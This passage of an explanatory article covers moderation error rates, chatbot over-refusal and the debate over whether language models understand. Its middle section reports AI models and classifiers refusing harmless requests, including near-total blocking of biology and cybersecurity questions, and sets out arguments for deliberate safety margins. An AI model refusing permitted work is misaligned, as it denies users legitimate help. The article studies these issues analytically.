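The same arithmetic may explain a high error rate at Meta. EFF cites leaked company documents showing that Meta's tools for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 percent of the time. This probably means that 77 percent of the deletions were wrong, not that the tools deleted 77 percent of all nonviolent Arabic posts, which would be far worse. The tools are also several years old.

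Human reviewers who read all million posts and had the same error rates would also remove 9,950 harmless ones. Suppose they also caught 4,300 violations, and a new system improved on both numbers by the percentages Meta gives. It would catch 4,730 violations and wrongly remove about 8,660 posts. The harmless share of removals would fall only from 70 to 65 percent.

People mostly review posts that software or other users have already flagged. Violations are much more common among flagged posts, so a larger share of the reviewers' removals are correct. Comparing their removals with those of a system that scans everything would make the reviewers look better than they are.

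A second check can greatly reduce wrongful removals. If a person with the same error rates as the system reviewed the 14,700 flagged posts, and their mistakes were independent of the system's, only about 100 harmless posts would be removed, along with about 4,510 violations. Harmless posts would then make up about 2 percent of removals. But people may also misjudge the posts that software misclassifies. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 20 percent of the system's false alarms, 1,990 harmless posts would be removed, or 31 percent of removals.

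The second check doesn't have to be human, but a copy of the first system with the same information would probably repeat many of its mistakes. The same mistakes could also spread across platforms that share a model. According to *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, most platforms use ready-made language models, so a handful of models shape what people can say across many sites.

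### Appeals and human review

An appeal is a second check and can supply facts missing from the post, so EFF wants human moderators to decide every appeal promptly.

That would be expensive, but far less expensive than having people review everything. On the invented platform, moderators would read at most 14,700 posts out of a million, even if every user who lost a post appealed. Many users wouldn't appeal, so some mistakes would remain.

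It is unclear how many appeals human reviewers decide at Meta. Constantin describes the process as largely automated. In its March announcement, Meta promised that people would play a key role in appeals over disabled accounts, but it did not say how many they would handle.

EFF accepts that companies will use AI to moderate and is concerned with the conditions under which they do so. It recognises that automation can spare moderators work that often involves viewing horrific material for little pay and seriously harms their mental health, although the people who label such material to train the models face similar harm. It mainly recommends that software help moderators, for example by deciding which posts they see first, rather than replace them. It also wants companies to audit their systems for bias, with particular attention to conflict zones and languages with little training data,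 and it opposes laws that would effectively force platforms to automate.

The Oversight Board wants automated tools to take language, nuance and political context into account. Its criticism of the No Kings suspension was more practical and concerned cross-check, a Meta programme that guarantees human review before certain decisions against important civic accounts. The Board could not understand why No Kings was not in the programme. Cross-check might have prevented the suspension, but it protects only listed accounts, so it would not help someone like Hanson.

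Neither appeals nor cross-check will find violations that a system misses, because people who post hateful content have no reason to complain when it stays up. Such content may have become more common on X after the company dismantled much of its trust and safety operation in 2022. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that derogatory terms for gay men became 58 percent more common and those for transgender people 62 percent, according to APC. X had also restored suspended accounts, so staff cuts may explain only part of the rise, and counting words doesn't distinguish attacks from reclaimed uses.

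The speed of a review matters as much as who decides. Instagram's notice gave Nixon until 25 April 2027 to appeal, almost six months after the election. In Brazil, under a court order, Meta told the judges that a person would review within two hours any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

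## Why do chatbot safety filters refuse harmless requests and pass harmful ones?

A safety filter refuses a harmless request when it weighs an alarming topic more heavily than the signs of what the person wants, or when the text has too few of those signs. Leading chatbots now rarely refuse a question just because it contains a frightening word, but they still refuse many harder borderline requests. The separate filters around some of them also block a lot of harmless work in biology and cybersecurity. Some of these refusals are deliberate, because developers would rather turn away harmless users than miss a dangerous one.

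### Two layers

Developers train a chatbot to refuse by giving it examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, or by rewarding it for declining such requests, and it learns to decline similar ones. Separate guard models, often called classifiers, can block either the request or the reply. OpenAI uses both methods for GPT-6 Astra and also looks for misuse afterwards.

Either layer can mistake the topic of a request for its intent. Someone who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a running program written in Python, a programming language. If most of the training requests containing "kill" were about violence, a model may have learned to treat the word as a reason to refuse, and a guard model can learn the same shortcut from its own labelled examples. Refusing this question is a misreading because the words "Python process" make the meaning clear.

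A nurse checking a prescription and a person at risk of self-harm could use exactly the same words to ask how much of a common medicine is dangerous. Nobody could tell from the question alone which of them was asking, just as a moderator can't judge some posts without knowing who wrote them. A chatbot that refuses to answer may have read the question correctly and lack only information about the person.

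Harmful requests can also escape notice when their surface form is unfamiliar to the filter.

### How often chatbots refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with prompts that look unsafe but are not. An early test, *XSTest* (2023), found that several leading models of the time often refused such prompts. One configuration of Meta's Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon on the grounds that the question was "not meaningful", while another configuration answered it. *XSTest* attributes the refusals to models being too sensitive to certain words.

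Later tests cover more subjects and count evasive replies. OR-Bench, for example, sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 OR-Bench prompts from ten sensitive categories and counted both kinds of refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) had human raters count a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core information. By that rule, a chatbot that answered the medicine question with general safety advice would count as refusing. Refusal rates from tests with different rules are therefore hard to compare.

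The broadest recent comparison is *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026). In August 2026, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reply counted as a refusal only if two models from other developers both judged it to be one. The six models refused between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of the XSTest prompts, but between 15.2 and 45.2 percent of those in FalseReject, a newer collection of requests that look harmful but have an innocent reading.

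The XSTest result suggests that leading models have largely stopped making the Python mistake. Some of the improvement could come from training on the test, which has been public since 2023. The FalseReject result shows that harder cases remain a problem, but it does not measure how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, because few people send a chatbot a series of requests chosen to look harmful. FalseReject also set its own standard for which requests were harmless, and some of the refusals may be defensible.

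Chance also affects which prompts a model refuses. Jordan ran the refused prompts four more times, except those in the clearly harmful group. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts drew a refusal on some tries but not others.

Developers' own figures are much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports a test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model refused none of them when run without product instructions, and 0.34 percent with the instructions Anthropic uses in its claude.ai app.

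But Anthropic ran that test without the extra safeguards in its finished product, so the 0.34 percent leaves out anything those safeguards would have blocked. They can greatly affect the refusal rate. On OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult part of OR-Bench, Jordan found that most of Claude Opus 5's refusals came from classifiers rather than the model itself.

The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, triggered far more often on some subjects than on others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that they would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. When they did, a less capable Claude model answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index, mostly science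 questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. The average across sessions was low because most sessions involve neither subject, but a biologist asking about biology would have been blocked almost every time.

All these tests count a refusal as wrong only if the request is safe, and *Blind Refusal* (2026) argues that this definition is too narrow. Models also refuse to help people get around rules that are absurd, unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority, without considering whether the rule deserves to be enforced. Tests of safe prompts leave these requests out because they involve breaking a rule. Deciding whether such a refusal is wrong requires judging the rule, and people will disagree about some rules.

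### Refusals that developers choose

Suppose a developer considers answering a harmful request 19 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, and let p be the chance that a particular request is harmful. Refusing causes a loss of 1 if the request is harmless, so its expected loss is 1 − p. Answering causes a loss of 19 if the request is harmful, so its expected loss is 19p. Refusing has the lower expected loss when 1 − p is less than 19p, which means when p is above 1/(1 + 19), or 5 percent.

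At that threshold, the filter should refuse a request that is 90 percent likely to be harmless. If 10 of 100 such requests are harmful, answering all 100 does 190 units of harm, and refusing all 100 does 90. The 90 users with harmless requests can fairly complain, but the refusals don't prove that the filter misread anything, because it may have estimated the risk correctly and applied the threshold it was given.

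The threshold for refusing a request falls as the possible harm grows. If allowing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, as it might be for biological weapons, the filter should refuse any request with more than a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful.

Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely to be harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It went further in biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

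Sending blocked requests to a weaker model makes each wrong block less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. But the same arithmetic then justifies more wrong blocks. If the weaker model's answer is good enough to reduce the harm of a wrong block from 1 to 0.2, the threshold for blocking drops from 5 percent to about 1 percent.

For some requests, the user's intent matters little. Anthropic restricts some work on building advanced language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's reason, a concern about helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. A researcher with an innocent purpose could still trigger the restriction because it applies to the work itself.

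A developer's choice of a wide safety margin is hard to separate from the classifier's misreading of requests, because the margin is needed partly to make up for an imprecise classifier. If 10 of 100 biology questions are harmful, a crude classifier that recognises only the topic gives each question a 10 percent chance of harm. With a threshold of 5 percent, it blocks all 100. A better classifier might give 80 of the questions a 1 percent chance and the other 20 a 46 percent chance. With the same threshold, it would block only those 20, of which about 11 would be harmless, and miss about one harmful question. Wrong refusals would fall from 90 to about 11, even if the developer still weighed wrong refusals against missed harmful questions in the same way.

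Anthropic tried to make this kind of improvement in August 2026. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Anthropic says users should now see far fewer of them when they ask about symptoms or lab results, so the earlier version had been triggering on some ordinary questions. It also says the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests, but it doesn't report how many it misses, so the drop could partly reflect a more permissive classifier rather than a more accurate one.

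Fable models still pass many requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers the current Fable 5.2, says users should expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity requests, even though the models can assist with routine work.

### Written instructions

A developer can write out its safety policy and include it with every request to the chatbot. Anthropic tested several models with no instructions and then with claude.ai's system prompt, the text that the app places before each conversation. Anthropic credits the safety instructions in that prompt with improving how Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests.

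| Model | Unsafe replies to harmful requests, no instructions | Unsafe replies, with instructions | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

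With the instructions, every model gave fewer unsafe replies but refused more harmless requests. Greater caution alone would produce that pattern, so the table doesn't show that the instructions made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The same doubt applies to ShieldGemma, because adding a sentence about reclaimed slurs made it more lenient towards derogatory posts too.

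The instructions may still be worth having. For Fable 5.1, they prevented 486 unsafe replies per 10,000 harmful requests and added 34 refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. If an unsafe reply is 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the instructions do more good than harm as long as more than about one in 270 of the sensitive requests is harmful. This calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, which Anthropic wrote itself.

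Better training could reduce wrong refusals without relying on instructions. *Refuse without Refusal* compared two groups of models, one trained on refusals that contained a stock statement and a reason, and the other on refusals that contained only the reason. The second group answered more of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. This may be because a model can learn to give the same stock statement whenever it sees alarming words, while a reason has to fit the particular request. The models included Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and old, so the benefit for a leading model could be smaller.

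### Information about the conversation and the user

Earlier messages can clarify an ambiguous question. If the person asking about a dangerous dose has just pasted in a hospital ward's medication chart, the question is probably professional. If they have said they can't go on, the chatbot should respond to that first. OpenAI says it has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from more than one conversation.

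A filter is also more likely to raise a false alarm when it has more text to check. The checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats, so Anthropic warns that material the user never typed can cause a block. A user who switches back to Fable after a fallback to another model may trigger the filter again, because the original request is still in the conversation.

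The user's identity can also help a filter judge a request. Anyone can type "I'm a nurse", so the claim is much stronger evidence if somebody has checked it. Organisations that work in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without its strong safeguards in those fields, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Verification might reduce the chance that a virology question is harmful from 10 percent to 0.5 percent, so a filter with the same threshold should now allow it.

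Verification helps less with the medicine question because most people who ask it have no institution to vouch for them. A verified nurse may also be at risk, since a credential is evidence of someone's work and only indirect evidence of what they intend when they ask.

Information about users can also make a filter stricter. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If the flags are accurate, this spares everyone else some wrong refusals, but a person flagged by mistake will get more.

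### Partial answers

A chatbot can give a partial answer instead of answering in full or refusing. For the medicine question, it could point to the limit on the label, explain that anyone who may have taken too much needs urgent help even if they feel well, and ask what prompted the question. The nurse would lose a little time and could look up the rest in a clinical reference, while the person at risk would get something more useful than a refusal.

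An example with invented penalties shows when a partial answer is the best choice. Suppose again that a wrong refusal has a penalty of 1 and a full answer to a harmful request has a penalty of 19, and that a partial answer has a penalty of 0.3 if the request is harmless and 3 if it is harmful. At a 10 percent chance of harm, the expected penalty is 1.9 for a full answer, 0.9 for a refusal and 0.57 for a partial answer. The partial answer has the lowest expected penalty at any chance of harm between about 2 and 19 percent. If the only options were a full answer and a refusal, the better choice within that range would be to answer below 5 percent and refuse above it.

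The harm from 3 depends on whether the partial answer leaves out the dangerous details, and models don't always leave them out. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose for an illegal drug but gave specific details about making an injection safer. Replies about illegal substances accounted for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the table's first column of results. Many of the replies that Anthropic marked as unsafe for this kind of detail actively discouraged drug use, and the company describes its grading as deliberately conservative. Someone who works with drug users to prevent infections and overdoses might have marked some of them as good answers.

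## Do these failures show that the models do not understand?

The failures generally show that models' understanding is unreliable and varies a lot between subjects, not that it is absent, though a few show that a particular model understood nothing of what it was supposed to be judging. Some philosophers hold that no language model could understand anything, but the most famous argument for that view would apply just as well to a model that never made a mistake.

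### The argument from brittleness

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that understands a question gives the same answer after an irrelevant change to it.
2. Language models often give a different answer after such a change.
3. Therefore, language models do not understand the questions.

For some systems, such failures are good evidence that the model does not understand. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped give away the answers. When they removed these cues, BERT did little better than chance.

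The first premise is too strong, because people also fail the standard it sets, and we don't conclude that they can't reason. Many people accept the invalid argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they already believe the conclusion. They also find it easier to check a rule about under-age drinkers than a rule with the same logic about letters and numbers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites evidence that content sways language models in much the same way.

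People answer questions about values less consistently than models do. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people's answers to rephrased questions agreed about 85 percent of the time, compared with 90 to 100 percent for nine models. Such questions have no right answer, so people may well be more consistent on medical questions. Still, the result suggests that consistency alone is a poor sign of understanding.

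A more reasonable premise is that an agent that understands a question will *mostly* give the same answer when irrelevant details change. How much variation to allow depends on how people do on the same questions, which most of the exam studies didn't measure. In one that did, doctors got about a third of the medical questions wrong when the questions were designed so that habitual answers would fail.

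The second premise is true of only some models and changes. Many of the largest drops in accuracy followed relevant changes, such as a falsified regulation. Shuffling the answer options barely affected eight recent reasoning models on a law school admission test.

Even if both premises hold, something other than a missing concept may have caused the failure. Millière and Buckner borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence (what a system can do) and performance (what it does on a particular occasion). A model that misreads a picture, for example, may still have the concept it needs. The distinction also applies to successes, since a model can use a shortcut to reach the right answer without having the competence.

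### The Chinese room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person uses the rules to match symbols and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

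The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still not know what the symbols meant. But a rulebook good enough for any conversation would have to be organised to track what the conversation was about. A trained model corresponds to that organisation rather than to the person following the rules, and Searle's answer doesn't show that the organisation lacks understanding.

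Brittleness has no bearing on the Chinese room dispute, because the room's answers are perfect by assumption. The two sides may disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) asks readers to imagine a being that differs from a person only in having no conscious experience. Anyone who denies that this being understands is using a definition of understanding that no exam can test.

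The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected these words to anything in the world.

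Researchers were divided on this question. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey in which 51 percent of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

One reply is that words can refer to things through a community of speakers. A person who knows almost nothing about Kepler can still refer to him, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to Kepler. A model trained on those speakers' text might inherit the connection. But Millière and Buckner explain that the original version of this theory required each speaker to intend to use the name as others had, and that it is unclear whether a model can intend anything.

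Another reply is that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine exists, and text is full of evidence about how such concepts relate to others. Critics doubt that statistical links between words are the right kind of relation.

The octopus is also a poor comparison for current models. It overheard two people chatting, whereas models learn from a vast range of writing that covers bears, sticks and weapons. Many also process images, and developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Millière and Buckner discuss the view that training on ratings, by rewarding factual accuracy, can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. The octopus argument may still apply to a model that has only learned to continue text, but its prediction of helplessness in new situations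 has held up poorly.

### Judging by what a system can do

Functional accounts treat understanding as an ability. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) defines a subject by a set of questions, and understanding the subject as being able to answer them satisfactorily. Nobody can ask every question, so a test has to sample them. A model that gets 1 percent of the questions wrong has about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of answering 300 randomly chosen questions without an error. A perfect score on such a sample is therefore good evidence of an error rate below 1 percent.

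That conclusion applies only to the kinds of question that could have been in the sample. A perfect score on tidy exam questions is weak evidence of how a model would do on the same questions with typing errors or a missing image. On this account, a model can understand a subject as the exam presents it without understanding the wider subject a doctor deals with.

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, offer a more pragmatic account. Nobody can observe another person's understanding, and people attribute it to each other because doing so helps them predict behaviour. By that standard, the brittleness results count against attributing human-like understanding to a model wherever the attribution leads to bad predictions. Someone who assumes that a model with a 95 percent exam score will notice that a patient has no brain may be badly surprised.

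The classic objection to judging understanding by ability is the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine called Blockhead. It stores a reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one, so it talks intelligently without understanding anything. Language models are not Blockheads, because they produce text that was not in their training data and their capacity to memorise is limited. But the example illustrates why many philosophers care about how a system produces its answers.

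### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will reveal the mistake when asked to define one.

Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this idea by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels each example as fitting the concept or not. A keystone is a minimal set of examples such that any *human* interpretation that labels all of them correctly must also be correct everywhere else. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, a model could label the whole keystone correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. They call this Potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages.

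Researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce their own examples and edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write one, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

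The published failure rates were 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The first is on a doubled scale, where 1 means no better than guessing, so the models misjudged about 27 percent of the examples. The other two are ordinary error rates. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the doubling but then halves all three rates, which understates the last two.

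The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't establish understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't give the tasks to any people. They present examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but hand-picked examples can't establish a human error rate. The critic still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

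Some tasks also tested skills other than understanding the concept. In game theory, models had to construct games that met extra conditions, such as using no number twice or having a particular number of best outcomes. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of these, but a model that understood the concept could still fail through bad arithmetic.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested the models for consistency by asking each to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later to classify it. After halving the paper's doubled scores, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, less than 2 percent. A consistent but unusual view of the concepts would hardly explain GPT-4o's rate. The low rate for o3-mini suggests that such contradictions are not inevitable, though a model can also be consistently wrong.

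### What happens inside a model

Mitchell and Krakauer think the debate needs a broader idea of understanding. They argue that human understanding rests on compact mental models of cause and effect. Newton's law of gravity, for example, explained the planetary positions that Ptolemy had predicted with a complicated system of circles. In 2022 they saw only limited signs of such compact models in AI, but they suggested that enormous systems of correlations might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

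Training a model to predict words doesn't settle which of these it has, because training rewards good predictions however the model makes them. Researchers have therefore looked inside models, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews what they found.

Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages, and reached full strength only for that bridge. When they forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum, the model, asked about its physical form, said it was the bridge. The pattern therefore affects what the model writes. It also links many different wordings to one thing, which a model must do, among other things, to resist brittleness.

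A small model called Othello-GPT learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. It produced legal moves even in games whose openings were absent from its training data. Researchers trained a simple program to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, and the program was almost always right. When they altered the activity to flip a disc's colour, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it must have been using an internal record of the board.

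Another small model learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became almost perfect on new ones too. It had learned to treat numbers as angles. In effect, it scored each possible answer c to the sum a + b by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for several values of k. For 55 + 71, the difference between 126 and 13 is 113, so every cosine reaches its maximum at the right answer, 13. The method is general, so it works on sums the model had never seen.

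These examples show that training on prediction can produce more than a store of phrases, but Othello and this kind of addition are tiny, closed domains, so we can't conclude that a chatbot has a comparable model of a patient. Later research cited by Millière and Buckner suggests that even Othello-GPT tracks the board with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules.

The research most relevant to brittleness is on logic in larger models. Millière and Buckner report evidence that these models can form a general mechanism for judging whether a conclusion follows, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it when the conclusion is unbelievable. Beckmann and Queloz also conclude that models have sophisticated mechanisms alongside crude shortcuts. A model could therefore have the right method and still give the wrong answer because a shortcut overrode it.

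### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

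Claude can't have recalled the proof, because nobody had found one in 167 years. The proof is strong evidence that the model can do much more than match familiar questions to familiar answers. It also counts against some sceptics' claim that models succeed only on problems close to their training examples, since generations of mathematicians had failed to solve this one.

It is less clear how much Claude contributed to the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A proof needs only one successful attempt, so the result shows how good the model can be at its best, but not how often it would misread a simple question.

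The proof may turn out to be an example of the nonhuman understanding that Mitchell and Krakauer had in mind. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians may yet find a short explanation in the proof, since Lean requires far more detail than a person would write. If there isn't one, the proof will resemble Ptolemy's circles more than Newton's law, except that it is certainly correct.

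### Telling three explanations apart

These failures could mean that models have no understanding, that their understanding is uneven, or that it is unlike ours, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | When only the wording changes | When the meaning changes | Questions that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No understanding | The answer often changes | The answer changes only if a familiar cue does | Those that lack familiar cues |
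| Uneven understanding | The answer stays the same in some subjects but not others | The answer changes correctly in those same subjects | Those in weak subjects, as for a person with gaps |
| Understanding unlike ours | The answer usually stays the same | The answer usually changes correctly | Different ones from those that people with the same score miss |

The claim that models do not understand fits some models on some tasks, such as the model that beat radiologists without seeing the X-rays, the three models that gave the same answer to every insurance dispute, and BERT. It fits leading models poorly, because they did as well on new medical exams as on old ones, and GPT-5 often switched to the new correct answer when researchers replaced only the image.

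Uneven understanding explains more of the results, including why errors cluster on particular questions and why the same models can solve advanced maths problems but fail at easy puzzles. It also fits the Potemkin study, in which DeepSeek-R1 misjudged about 9 percent of the game theory examples but about 41 percent of the psychology examples. Some of that difference may come from the psychology labels, which relied on experts' opinions of Reddit posts.

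To show that models understand differently from people, we have to compare their mistakes with people's. *CogGym* (2026) made a similar comparison using published experiments on human cognition. When new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their average answers accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the original participants' answers (R² = 0.84). The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 62 percent. Two leading models tended to have trouble with the same experiments and gave more extreme, less varied judgments than people did, so the gap is probably not specific to one model.

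Other results make models look more like people. Believable conclusions mislead both, and the models also did worse on the questions that Japanese medical students found hard.

The same kind of comparison would work for altered exam questions. Suppose a group of doctors and a model each miss ten questions in the same altered set. If a second group of doctors misses seven of the ten questions the first group missed, but the model misses only two of them, the model's weaknesses differ from the doctors'. If the model also misses about seven, its understanding has gaps much like theirs.
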